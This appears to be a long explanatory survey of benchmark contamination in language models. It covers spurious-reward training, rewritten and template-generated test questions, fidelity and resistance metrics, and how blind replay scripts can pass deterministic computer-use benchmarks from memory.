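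The template can explain why the score rose, but not why it was 72.2% in the first place. Some of the correct answers may well come from memory, since the model could complete many of the questions. A gain from random rewards is a bad measure of score inflation because it depends on how poorly the original model performed under the test's prompt. A contaminated model that already performs well under that prompt may gain nothing.

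### How a random reward can have an effect

In the revised version of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to clipping. Random rewards should otherwise cancel out, because each answer is as likely to have a positive advantage as a negative one. If clipping limits each change to 20% of a token's current probability, a token at 50% can reach both limits, 40% and 60%. A token at 85% can reach the lower limit, 68%, but not the upper one, which would be 102%. Over many random updates, this asymmetry favors tokens that were already likely.

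Wu and colleagues use the same argument to explain how training could strengthen memorized answers, which tend to have high probabilities. But any strong habit also has high probabilities, so clipping does not help decide between the two accounts.

Clipping may not be the cause of the gains from random rewards. In the experiments for *Exploration vs Exploitation*, it affected at most 0.2% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tokens, and scores often improved when the researchers turned it off. In Shao and colleagues' own runs without clipping, scores rose or fell by chance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* also reports gains from random rewards in a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, and argues that contamination cannot be responsible. But the paper says that both the original Llama and DeepSeek-R1 show contamination on MATH-500, so this result does not rule contamination out. A smaller Qwen-Math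 model supports the paper's argument better, because it may well be contaminated but did not achieve similar gains.

### Looking for recall inside the model

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B for a mechanism that retrieves memorized answers. They compared problems the model solved all along to problems it solved only after training with spurious rewards, and treated the second group as leaked.

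Their results point to layers 18 to 20. When they restored the original weights in part of those layers, accuracy on the supposedly leaked MATH-500 problems fell from 98% to 86%. Accuracy hardly changed on LiveMathBench or on the problems the model had always solved. They also built a detector that suppresses certain neurons only when layer 19 shows signs of recall. It intervened on 79 of 128 newly solved MATH-500 problems, but on none of 30 AIME 2025 problems or 100 LiveMathBench problems.

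These experiments show that the gains depend on particular layers, but the way the researchers chose the leaked problems makes it hard to conclude that the mechanism is memory. A problem can go from wrong to right because the model learned to handle the template. The original model got 78% of the "leaked" problems right in the restoration experiment, so many were probably borderline cases whose results almost any disturbance could change. The suppression also removed only 19 of the 128 successes.

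The results on Minerva Math raise another doubt. Yan and colleagues treat the benchmark as contaminated because spurious rewards sharply raised scores on it, and restoring the layers had a similar effect there. Yet Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete almost none of the benchmark's questions. The model may have memorized the solutions but not the wording of the questions, or the layers may do something more general than recall.

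### Clean and contaminated versions of the same model

None of the experiments on Qwen had a clean model for comparison. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* includes one, at a smaller scale. The researchers took four models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 families, and continued pre-training two versions of each. Both versions trained on about 25 billion tokens, but the exposed version's first 2 billion included five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test sets. The researchers then trained both versions on the benchmarks' official training questions, using either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO.

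Training on the test items sharply raised the exposed models' scores, which then fell back to about the level of the clean models. Post-training reopened the gap. After either fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, the exposed models outscored the clean ones by at least 2 points in nearly every comparison, and by as much as 4. Fine-tuning inflated scores more than reinforcement learning did in every model except the smallest.

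The effects of fine-tuning and GRPO differed more on two related tests, HumanEval and GSM-Plus, which consists of altered GSM8K problems. After fine-tuning, the exposed models' scores were inflated only on the leaked benchmarks. After GRPO, the exposed models also did somewhat better than the clean ones on the related tests. In mathematics, the gap between the gains on the leaked benchmark and the related test grew with model size after fine-tuning and shrank with model size after GRPO.

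The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning turned part of what was learned from the leaked problems into a more general skill. GSM-Plus is weak evidence for this because it consists of altered versions of those problems, and a model that has memorized an original may do better on the altered version. HumanEval is a more independent test. The GSM8K scores are still inflated even if some of the gain carries over to other tasks.

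The differences are also small compared with the uncertainty. If two models each score about 50%, the study's formula gives a margin of error on the difference of nearly 4 points for GSM8K, which has 1,319 test questions, and about 6 points for MBPP, which has 500. The formula leaves out variation between training runs. The main support for the result is that the differences are in the same direction across models and benchmarks.

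This seems to conflict with *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, in which GRPO reduced the inflation from 8.8 to 5.0 points. The timing of the leak may explain the difference. In that experiment, the model learned the leaked solutions in fine-tuning immediately before GRPO, so its advantage was already at full strength. Here, the models had trained on 23 billion tokens of other text since the leak and had a lost advantage to recover.

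### Training environments with the same source as a benchmark

Reinforcement learning data can also resemble a benchmark because both come from the same source. A developer might train a coding agent on bugs from the software project that supplies the test, a web agent on the website used in the test, or a reasoning model on puzzles from the generator that produced the test.

*Mirage or Method?* describes training models on SynLogic, a collection of 35 types of artificial logic puzzle, and testing them on held-out SynLogic puzzles and other benchmarks. With correct rewards, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct improved by 20.2 points on SynLogic, by 10.5 on the reasoning benchmark BBH and by only 0.2 on its harder successor, BBEH. The training seems to have helped mostly with the same kind of puzzle. Qwen2.5-7B fits this pattern less well. It gained 41.1 points on SynLogic but 55.2 on KOR-Bench's Operation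 tasks, so it had clearly learned something that carried over.

Practice on different puzzles of the same type is not contamination under the counterfactual definition. The boundary is harder to draw for software. Suppose an agent trains on a recent Django bug and is tested on an older one. The recent copy of Django's code already contains the fix for the older bug, so the training environment would include the answer even if the tasks are otherwise unrelated. A search for matching task descriptions would not reveal this.

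In the Grok 4.5 leak, the code behind a benchmark ended up in training data, but Cursor did not say that the code was used as a reinforcement learning environment. To measure such overlap for coding and web agents, researchers would have to compare the projects, sites and generators used in training with those behind the benchmark, then check whether models do better on tasks drawn from the shared ones than on equally difficult tasks from elsewhere. Outsiders can rarely do either without access to the training data.

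## Replacing or rewriting test questions

When a benchmark's questions have leaked, evaluators can test models on different ones. Some collect questions written after the model's training cutoff. Others generate new versions of a question from a template, or have a language model reword the old questions. These methods make a memorized answer harder to use, but a model may still benefit from remembering other things, such as the steps of a solution.

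### Collecting newer questions

LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark from 2024, keeps adding new problems from websites such as LeetCode. As Chen, Pusarla and Ray (2025) explain in *DyCodeEval*, the benchmark uses each problem's date to decide which models to test on it. LiveBench does something similar with questions from sources such as recent mathematics competitions.

Suppose a website publishes this problem on March 10, 2025: "Given the start and end times of a day's deliveries, find the smallest number of vans that can make them all." A model whose training data ends in December 2024 cannot have seen it. If another model's data runs to June 2025, that model may have seen the problem, so a fair comparison of the two can only use problems published after June.

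This method assumes that developers accurately report when their training data ends, including the data for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and that problems are as new as their dates suggest. Some problems are older, like the MMLU-Pro questions that were already in a 2020 corpus. The method also assumes that new problems are about as hard as old ones.

A model can still use what it remembers of similar problems. The van problem is a standard exercise about booking meeting rooms, moved to a different setting, so a model that knows the usual solution can reuse it. The protection is also temporary, because the next model may train on the problem itself.

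New questions are expensive to write. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, put the cost of GPQA's 448 expert questions at more than $120,000. LiveCodeBench avoids most of this cost by using problems that people write for other purposes, but it depends on those people to keep writing them.

### Generating questions from a template

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates. One question describes a collection of 62 toys, made up of 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and an unknown number of bouncy balls. There are 62 − 31 − 8 − 9 = 14 balls. The template replaces the numbers with variables, so the answer becomes *total* − *x* − *y* − *z*. With 200 toys, including 40 blocks, 25 stuffed animals and 30 rings, the answer is 105.

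A model that has memorized the answer 14 can't reuse it on the new question, but it can still reuse a memorized method, because the same three subtractions solve every version. The RandomCalculation problems in the previous section have no source question, so they leave even less to memorize.

Writing templates takes work. For each template, people had to mark the variables, choose a range of values for each variable and add conditions, such as requiring a whole-number answer. They then checked ten generated questions per template by hand. Testing a model on 50 versions of each of the 100 questions also means collecting 5,000 answers instead of 100.

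The method assumes that changing the numbers does not make a question harder. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models from 2024, and 21 of them scored higher on the 100 original questions than they typically did on the 50 new sets. The researchers suggested that the originals had leaked into the training data, and also that the models were imitating familiar solutions instead of reasoning.

The scores of one model, Phi-3.5-mini, varied by about 15 points across the 50 sets, which Mirzadeh and colleagues considered remarkable. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, published in ICLR Blogposts, points out that chance alone produces such variation. If a model has a probability *p* of solving each question, its score on 100 independent questions has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/100). Phi-3.5-mini averaged 82.1%, so its standard deviation would be 3.8 points, and 50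 such scores would typically span about 17 points.

The new numbers were also larger. In the toy template, the total ranges from 100 to 500 and the number of balls from 85 to 200, so the template cannot produce the original question with its 62 toys and 14 balls. The blog post estimates that Phi-3.5-mini would get all the arithmetic right 82.1% of the time with these ranges and 86.6% of the time with smaller, more realistic ones. That 4.5-point difference is close to the model's 5.9-point drop on GSM-Symbolic. But the estimated difference for Llama 3 8B was only 0.8 points, and the calculation covers just one template.

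Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models using a statistical model that allows some questions to be harder than others and treats versions of the same question as related. Only eight models showed a statistically significant change in accuracy, even without a correction for running 20 tests. They confirmed that numbers in the new questions tended to be larger, and adjusting for this removed the significance in four of the eight. For two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, they found no explanation except reliance on learned patterns. The other results do not show that the models were uncontaminated, because a test with only 100 original questions can miss a moderate drop.

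GSM-Symbolic is best known for another experiment, in which adding an irrelevant remark to each question cut GPT-4o's score from 94.9% to 63.0%. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated it with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original remarks were not public, so the researchers had Opus write new ones. They again saw large drops, but many of the new remarks could reasonably change the answer, such as a mention that the goods had cost €12 the month before. When they kept only the 117 of 945 questions that GPT-5.5 judged unambiguous, the drops shrank to between 0 and 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Using a language model as the filter may have favored remarks that language models find easy to ignore. Still, the experiment shows that an edit meant to preserve the answer can change the question.

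### Rewriting existing questions

DyCodeEval rewrites programming problems while keeping their solutions and tests. One problem is to write a function that splits a string into words at commas and spaces. In the rewritten version, the programmer is building a recommendation system and has to split users' social media posts into words to find keywords.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet does the rewriting in four steps:

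1. It proposes settings, such as banking or healthcare, and the program picks one at random.
2. It gives each input of the function a meaning in that setting.
3. It rewrites the problem to fit.
4. It checks that the new problem has the same meaning as the old one and that the old solution still solves it. If either check fails, the process starts again.

Fifty settings with 50 sets of meanings each give 2,500 combinations. Ten rewrites of a problem have about a 2% chance of using the same combination twice, so a model is unlikely to get a text it has already seen. It can still reuse a memorized program if it recognizes the task behind the story. Yang and colleagues' experiment with reworded GSM8K questions shows that models can connect a reworded question to the original.

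Chen and colleagues fine-tuned small models on leaked problems and gave them three attempts at each problem. Llama-3.2-3B's success rate rose from 35% to 88% on the original problems. When each attempt used a different rewrite, the rate fell from 31% to 24%. The 1-billion-parameter version's rate rose from 22% to 82% on the originals and fell from 17% to 13% on the rewrites. Rewriting removed the inflation, but the exposed models then scored lower than the clean ones, possibly because fine-tuning on a small set of problems had damaged their general ability.

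The method assumes that changing a problem's story does not change its difficulty. CodeLlama-13B, which the researchers had not deliberately contaminated, scored 48% on the original problems and 37% on the rewrites. The originals may have been in its training data, or the rewrites may be harder. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some rewrites include too much information and could confuse a reader.

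Automatic rewriting replaces human authors, but it needs a strong model. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, 95% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rewrites were consistent with the original problem, compared with 83% for the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku. Sonnet's 5% of faulty rewrites still matter, because a memorized solution helps a model especially on faulty problems.

Some coding benchmarks give the model a program and ask what it does. *Is Your Benchmark Still Useful?* (2025) introduces a framework that changes the program without changing its behavior. For example, a short program might add up the numbers above 2 in the list 1, 3, 5 and print 8. Renaming its variables and replacing its loop with an equivalent one makes it look different, but it still prints 8. Software can make these changes, and the answer key stays the same. But a memorized answer also stays correct, so the method only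 works if the model fails to recognize the program.

All ten models in that study scored significantly worse on the changed programs, and some moved far up or down the ranking. The paper concludes that the method resists contamination, but the scores may have dropped because the unfamiliar code was harder to read.

### Why total scores are not enough

Sun and colleagues examined 20 ways of updating a benchmark, starting with how earlier researchers had judged them. Some considered an update successful if a contaminated model scored lower on the new version. Others checked whether the contaminated model's score on the new version matched the clean model's score on the original. An invented example with five items, each scored 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, shows how both checks can mislead.

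| Model and items | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean model, original items | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| Exposed model, original items | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Clean model, rewritten items | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| Exposed model, rewritten items | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 60% |

Rewriting cuts the exposed model's score from 100% to 60%, which is also the clean model's score on the original items. But the exposed model still scores 20 points higher than the clean one on the rewritten test. The rewrite made item 2 harder, while the exposed model still benefits from memory on items 4 and 5, and these errors cancel out in the exposed model's total.

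Sun and colleagues therefore compare results item by item. They use the normalized Hamming distance, which is the share of items on which two rows of results differ:

*H*(*x*, *y*) = (number of items where *x*ᵢ ≠ *y*ᵢ) / *n*.

Fidelity measures whether a clean model gets the same results before and after the update. The clean model's two rows differ only on item 2, so

fidelity = 1 − *H*(clean on original, clean on rewritten) = 1 − 1/5 = 0.8.

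Contamination resistance measures whether training on the original items changes the results on the updated ones. The bottom two rows differ on items 1, 4 and 5, so

resistance = 1 − *H*(clean on rewritten, exposed on rewritten) = 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.

An update needs to score well on both fidelity and contamination resistance. An unchanged benchmark has perfect fidelity but no resistance. Replacing GSM8K with history questions would probably give high resistance, but the benchmark would no longer test math.

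### Testing 20 ways to update a benchmark

The researchers started with 14 open models and excluded four that at least one of three contamination detectors had flagged on at least one benchmark. The remaining ten had 3 to 34 billion parameters. The five benchmarks were ARC-Challenge, MMLU, GSM8K, TruthfulQA (which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions), and RepliQA. RepliQA asks about invented people and places and came out in December 2024, so the models could not have seen it.

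They then contaminated each model with each benchmark by fine-tuning. In mild contamination, the model trained on three copies of the benchmark mixed with 20,000 other examples. In intensive contamination, it trained on the benchmark alone, three times over. The effect varied widely. Intensive contamination raised Yi-1.5-34B's RepliQA score by 92.9 points but Falcon3-10B's by only 1.9.

GPT-4o applied the 20 strategies. Sixteen were meant to preserve the meaning of a question, for instance by replacing words with synonyms, adding typing errors, translating it or shuffling the answer options. The other four created a new question from the old one. For example, a question about the products of a reaction between hydrochloric acid and sodium hydroxide became one about how that reaction compares with other neutralization reactions.

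These are some of the results on MMLU, averaged over the ten models:

| Strategy | Fidelity | Resistance, mild | Resistance, intensive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 1.000 | 0.882 | 0.852 |
| Synonyms | 0.935 | 0.888 | 0.859 |
| Typing errors | 0.927 | 0.883 | 0.854 |
| ITD: reword the question and options, add a relevant scene | 0.836 | 0.899 | 0.877 |
| MPA: the same, plus an extra wrong option and shuffled options | 0.686 | 0.901 | 0.889 |
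| New question in the same style | 0.696 | 0.912 | 0.893 |
| New question about analyzing relationships | 0.666 | 0.970 | 0.964 |
| New question about basic facts and ideas | 0.655 | 0.971 | 0.965 |

Small edits to the questions barely reduced the effect of contamination. After intensive contamination, exposed and clean models got different results on 14.8% of the unchanged questions and 14.1% of the questions with synonyms. MPA reduced this share to 11.1%, and new questions about basic facts reduced it to 3.5%, but those new questions also changed the clean models' results on about a third of the items.

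The worst strategies lowered fidelity without improving resistance. On ARC-Challenge, one strategy was to translate the questions into Chinese, reword the options and add a wrong one. Its fidelity was 0.726, and its resistance under mild contamination was 0.893, compared with 0.923 for the unchanged benchmark.

No meaning-preserving strategy was significantly more resistant than the unchanged questions on every benchmark. Sun and colleagues tested the four strategies that create new questions on two benchmarks, ARC-Challenge and MMLU. These strategies were significantly more resistant than the unchanged questions on both, but their fidelity was only 0.655 to 0.766. The researchers conclude that no strategy combines high fidelity with high resistance.

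The results on RepliQA seem to contradict this. Translating its questions into Chinese gave a fidelity of 0.962. Resistance was 0.966 under mild contamination and 0.959 under intensive contamination, compared with 0.709 and 0.597 for the unchanged benchmark. The researchers left RepliQA out of their overall comparison because some strategies need answer options, which it does not have.

Translation prevented the models from using what they had memorized, but the high fidelity means little here because clean models can answer hardly any questions about invented facts. Yi-1.5-34B gained 92.9 points from contamination, so it must have scored at most 7.1% before. A model that fails almost everything before and after an update gets nearly the same results on both versions, whatever the update does. Even if the two versions were unrelated, a model that scored 5% on each would get the same result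 on about 90% of the items.

### Limits of the study

Resistance falls when contamination changes a model's result on a question in either direction, so it measures more than score inflation. On unmodified GSM8K questions, mild contamination raised the models' scores by 11.5 points on average but changed the result on about 25% of questions. About 18% of questions therefore went from wrong to right, and about 7% went from right to wrong.

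Some of these changes probably come from fine-tuning itself. The clean models had no extra training, while the exposed models in the mild condition also trained on 20,000 other examples. A better comparison would give the clean model the same fine-tuning without the test items, as the counterfactual definition requires. The same problem affects results on the unchanged benchmark, so the comparison between strategies is more reliable than the absolute figures.

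It is also uncertain whether the models treated as clean were uncontaminated, since detectors miss many leaks and one of the ten models belongs to the Phi family, which did worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K. If a model had already memorized some items, the deliberate leak would change fewer of its results, and resistance would look higher than it was.

The contamination also came at the end of training. A model that met the items early in pre-training might have forgotten many of them, and a reasoning model might use them differently. The researchers did not contaminate any models through reinforcement learning. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, they took the option the model gave the highest probability, so the model did not write out any reasoning. Their results may therefore be weak evidence about whether rewriting works for current reasoning models.

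Requiring the same result on every item is the most debatable choice. Sun and colleagues argue that if a clean model solves a question but fails its rewritten version, the update may have changed what the question tests. Some of their examples support this. MPA turned a question about the voting age in general into one about the United States, which made the original answer wrong. An expert also found that the answer key was wrong for one of the newly generated questions.

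But a different result can also be harmless. If a model has an even chance of solving a question, a new wording can change the outcome without changing the difficulty. A new set of questions can also measure the same skill without matching the old set item by item. GSM1k does not have a counterpart for every GSM8K question, yet it is one of the best checks on GSM8K scores. Low fidelity is a reason to inspect an update, as Sun and colleagues recommend, but it does not prove that the new test is worse.

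### Later methods

Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, also object to comparing total scores. They study methods that leave the questions unchanged and suppress memorized answers by changing how a contaminated model generates its output. Their measures could also improve on fidelity and resistance.

Hou and colleagues first show that single answers are noisy. When they sampled one answer per GSM8K question from a clean Llama 2 model in two separate rounds, the results differed on 19% of questions. Measured this way, even an unchanged benchmark would have a fidelity of only 0.81. They instead sampled 50 answers per question to estimate the model's probability of solving it, which reduced the average difference between two rounds to 4 percentage points.

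They then compare these probabilities question by question. One earlier method, LNE-blocking, cut the gap in total score between a contaminated and a clean model from 32 points to 2. But the average gap on individual questions was still 19 points, because the method suppressed some answers too much and others too little.

When the clean model is weak, averaging over questions also favors methods that make the contaminated model fail. A method that made it fail every question would have an average gap of 22 points, compared with 38 for doing nothing. Hou and colleagues prevent this by grouping questions by how often the clean model solves them and weighting each group equally. The gap for failing every question then rises to 49 points, the worst of all, while their own method still leaves a gap of 19 points. The same correction would help with RepliQA, where constant failure looks like high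 fidelity.

Other researchers have continued to generate new questions. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested whether Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 could guess the wording of a missing answer option in its generated questions. The models succeeded much less often than on existing benchmarks, which suggests that they had not memorized the new questions. The test does not show whether having seen the source material gave them an advantage. *Revive Legacy Scientific Reasoning Benchmark by Growing Perturbation* proposes using a common framework to compare ways of altering older benchmarks.

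### A test with public and private seeds

All of these experiments either contaminate a model deliberately or look for signs of earlier leaks. The particle physicist who developed PARAMETR-Bench, a 2026 project, has taken a slower approach by publishing some test data in the hope that future models will train on it.

PARAMETR-Bench generates scientific data-analysis tasks from a seed, a number that fixes all the random choices, so the same seed always produces the same task. A new seed produces new data for the same kind of task. One task, for example, is to estimate distances from simulated stars. The generator creates the images, tables, text files and correct results. It also inserts those results into the grading criteria, so the criteria always match the data. The model being tested works as an agent without internet access, and another language model grades its report.

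The developer chose four public seeds and four private ones. Each set applies four main tasks to its four seeds, giving 16 task instances, which the judge grades on about 1,900 criteria. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 Mini and DeepSeek V4 Pro took both sets in May 2026. The developer then published the public seeds and their data, including the correct results, on Hugging Face, and plans to return to the experiment after about a year.

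If a future model does better on the public seeds than on the private ones, it may have memorized the published data. One set may also happen to be easier, so the fairest estimate would subtract the gap that existed before publication:

inflation ≈ (public − private score of a future model) − (public − private score of the 2026 models).

A small effect would be hard to detect with so few tasks. The 1,900 criteria are not independent, because an early mistake can cause many later ones. Scores also vary widely between runs and seeds. In a pilot with one seed, Gemini scored 74% with 10 turns and 65% with 15.

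If a model shows no gap between its scores on the public and private seeds, memorized data may not help, or the model may never have trained on it. The data might also have appeared only once or twice in a huge training set, which earlier experiments suggest would have little effect. The comparison also cannot detect a model that has learned how the generator works and what the grading rewards. A future model could learn this because the code for the tasks is public, and its scores would then rise on both sets of seeds, leaving the gap at zero.

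## Why an agent can pass a fixed environment from memory

Many agent benchmarks restore the same apps, files and starting screen for every run. Suppose the task is to add a contact to a phone. If the phone always starts on the same screen and responds the same way, a list of taps that worked once will work again, so an agent that has the list can add the contact without looking at the screen.

An environment is deterministic if the same actions from the same starting point always lead to the same result. An open-loop policy follows a fixed list of actions, while a closed-loop policy uses what it observes to choose each action. Researchers encountered this difference in video games years before language models could operate a computer.

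### Atari games and the Brute

The Arcade Learning Environment is a platform on which AI agents play dozens of games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. The console had no source of randomness, so a game always began in the same state and the same moves always had the same outcome. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) shows how an algorithm called the Brute exploits this. The Brute keeps a branching record of every sequence of actions it has tried and repeats the best one so far, occasionally taking a random action to look for a better one. Since nothing varies, it has to try an action only once at each point to learn what that action does there. In an earlier comparison, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

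Machado and colleagues' remedy, sticky actions, gives the game a 25% chance at each step of repeating the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. A sequence in which the action changes 20 times has a 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, chance of running exactly as planned, but an agent that watches the game can adjust when an action comes late.

The researchers trained the Brute with and without sticky actions, and did the same with DQN, a neural network that learns to play from the screen. The average scores were:

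| Game | Brute | Brute, sticky actions | DQN | DQN, sticky actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

With sticky actions, the Brute lost at least 62% of its score in every game, while DQN never lost more than 11%. This difference suggests that the Brute's losses weren't only due to the games becoming harder. Sticky actions do seem to make the games slightly harder, because a third method, which learns from hand-designed features of the screen, lost up to 19%.

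Other researchers had tried to prevent memorization by varying only the start of the game, for example by making the agent do nothing for a random number of steps. The game is still deterministic after that, and Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still perform well. With a limited number of possible starts, an agent can memorize a sequence of actions for each.

### Memorizing levels instead of moves

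An agent that watches the screen can also depend on memory. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) trained agents to collect objects in sets of 10 to 10,000 computer-generated mazes. In one experiment, they randomly assigned each object in a training maze a reward or a penalty and kept that assignment whenever the maze came up again. When rewards and penalties were equally likely, there was no general rule for which objects to collect, so an agent could do well only by memorizing each maze. Agents with small training sets still came close to the maximum score.

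Zhang and colleagues found that sticky actions and random starting positions did not reliably prevent or reveal this memorization. The likely reason is that the agents recognized the maze itself. An agent that remembers where the good objects are can still reach them after a delayed move or from a different corner.

Testing an agent on levels it has never seen reveals this kind of memory. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) built Procgen, a set of 16 games whose generated levels vary in layout, graphics, and the position and timing of enemies. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and tested them on new ones. In almost every game, agents with small training sets did much better on the levels they knew than on new ones, and it took as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap.

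They also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, which resembles the original Atari setup. The agents became competent at the first several levels in most games and seemed to be making progress. When the levels came in random order, the agents turned out to have learned almost nothing that applied to other levels.

A generator can also produce impossible levels. Cobbe and colleagues believe that more than 99% of the levels in each game are solvable but do not guarantee it.

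### A script that never looks at the screen

Computer-use agents are language models that operate ordinary software by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. In the Meta paper *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) tested whether a program could pass the benchmarks for these agents from memory alone. For each task, they recorded a frontier model's actions in a successful run. A script of about 1 megabyte then replayed the clicks, taps and keystrokes without observing the screen.

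The researchers tried this on three benchmarks. OSWorld consists of everyday tasks on a desktop computer, such as duplicating two slides in a presentation, and MobileWorld consists of tasks on a phone. Both restore the same starting state every time a task is run, while DigiWorld, the researchers' own phone benchmark, changes it. The recordings came from Claude Opus 4.6 for OSWorld and DigiWorld and from Gemini 3 Pro for MobileWorld. The model scores date from April 2026.

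| Benchmark | Frontier model | Blind script |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OSWorld | 70.6% | 71.1% |
| MobileWorld | 32.7% | 41.5% |
| DigiWorld | 45.7% | 6.9% |

The script did slightly better than its source on OSWorld and much better on MobileWorld. The MobileWorld figures cover only 96 of the benchmark's 201 tasks, because the others needed outside accounts, relied on services that were unstable on the researchers' machines, or were broken.

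### Why the script can beat its source

The script has an advantage because the model may fail a task several times before it succeeds, and the script needs only one success to copy. Suppose the model has a probability *p* of solving a task and makes *k* independent attempts. The probability that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*. If at least one succeeds, the researchers store it, and in a deterministic environment with a fixed start the stored actions are certain to work again. So, before anyone has made the recordings, the script's chance of passing the task is

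1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

This is also the model's pass@k on the task. Averaging over all the tasks gives the result that D'Oro and colleagues prove:

expected score of the script = the source model's pass@k.

With *p* = 0.3 and *k* = 5, all five attempts fail with a probability of 0.7⁵ = 0.168, so the script passes with a probability of 83.2%. With ten attempts, this rises to 97.2%. The model still passes only 30% of the time. If the model has a nonzero chance of passing each task, enough attempts will bring the script's score arbitrarily close to perfect.

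The script's expected score can never be lower than the model's. If each attempt fails with probability *q* = 1 − *p*, then all *k* attempts fail with probability *q*^*k*, which is at most *q*.

How much the script gains depends on how the model's successes are distributed. If the model solves each of 100 tasks 30% of the time, a script built from five attempts at each would pass about 83. If the model instead always solves the same 30 tasks and never solves the other 70, its average is also 30%, but the script stays at 30 however many attempts it copies from. The half-point gain on OSWorld could mean that Claude's results there were consistent from one attempt to the next. Failed replays could also have cancelled out some of the gain.

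D'Oro and colleagues conclude that pass@k on a static benchmark measures the capacity to memorize rather than the agent's ability. That goes a little too far, because the recordings still have to come from an agent that can solve each task at least once. Their objection to using pass@k for computer use is stronger. A programmer can generate five versions of a program, test them all and keep the one that works. An agent that sends money to the wrong person on its first attempt has already caused harm, so its chance of succeeding on a single attempt matters more.

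### When a recording fails to repeat

The proof assumes that everything repeats exactly, which is not quite true of OSWorld. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed its tasks and found that about 10% depend on live websites. One task is to find cars available from the 10th to the 11th of next month, so a recording that picks particular dates may be wrong a month later. Most of OSWorld's other features make replay easier. The median task takes at least six actions, and most take fewer than ten. For the roughly 8% of tasks that are impossible by design, the correct response is to say so, which a script can do without looking at anything.

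The successor, OSWorld 2.0, has much longer tasks, with an average run taking more than 300 steps, according to Snorkel AI. If each recorded step had a 1% chance of going wrong, a six-step recording would work 94% of the time and a 300-step one only 5%. But OSWorld 2.0 hosts its own copies of 31 websites instead of using the live internet, which makes scores easier to reproduce and should also make recordings easier to repeat.

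Some developers use replay openly, to save money on repeated tasks. *PreAct* (Li, 2026) turns an agent's successful run into a small program that checks the screen before each action and calls the agent back if something looks wrong. On 15 short phone tasks, removing the checks reduced the number completed by an average of only 0.67 in three matched comparisons, so repeating the actions blindly worked almost as well.

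Websites were harder. On 12 tasks from the web benchmark WebArena, Muscle-Mem, an existing system that replays actions blindly, failed to complete 50% to 67% of its replays and had to run the full agent again. A recording can also run to the end without completing the task. One of Li's programs filled in a contact form and pressed save, but no contact appeared.

Replay can be more flexible than D'Oro and colleagues' script. Li's programs leave blanks for details such as a name and phone number, so the same program can add any contact. *EchoPath* (Zhao, Shanmugham and colleagues, 2026) stores a small picture of each button and searches for it on the current screen. Zhao and colleagues recorded 159 OSWorld tasks that an agent had already solved, then changed the screen from 1920 × 1080 to 1600 × 900 pixels, which moves every button. Their system still completed 91.2% of the tasks. It could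 call a model when it failed to find a button, but it typically used about 20,000 tokens per task, compared with 572,000 for the original run.

A blind script is therefore the weakest form of memory an agent might use. A more flexible memory could score higher than the script's 6.9% on DigiWorld.

### Whether released models do this

The replay experiment shows that an agent can pass a fixed test from memory, but not that any released model does. The researchers gave the script its recordings, whereas a released model would have to encounter successful trajectories for those tasks in training, memorize them, and reproduce them during the test.

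D'Oro and colleagues say that static benchmarks largely measure whether an agent knows the correct sequence of actions. That is true of the script, but their experiment cannot show whether Claude found its solutions by reading the screen or remembered them. Claude's score of 45.7% on DigiWorld, where recorded actions rarely work, is evidence that it can read a screen. The two benchmarks contain different tasks, so the gap between that score and Claude's 70.6% on OSWorld does not measure how inflated the OSWorld score is.

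### How DigiWorld varies its tasks

DigiWorld follows five design principles, called PRISM. The grader should check the app's internal data instead of judging from screenshots. The apps should be realistic. Software should check that every version of a task makes sense. The environment should be self-contained, so that nothing outside it can change the result. Several features should vary independently. DigiWorld rates ten benchmarks against these principles and finds that none meets all five. OSWorld and MobileWorld both fail the principle on variation.

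The benchmark consists of 15 Android apps, built by hand for the purpose, which cover areas such as email, banking, shopping and travel. It has 387 task templates, which the researchers call scenarios. Four things can vary:

| What varies | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Task parameters | Send $50 to one person, or $200 to another |
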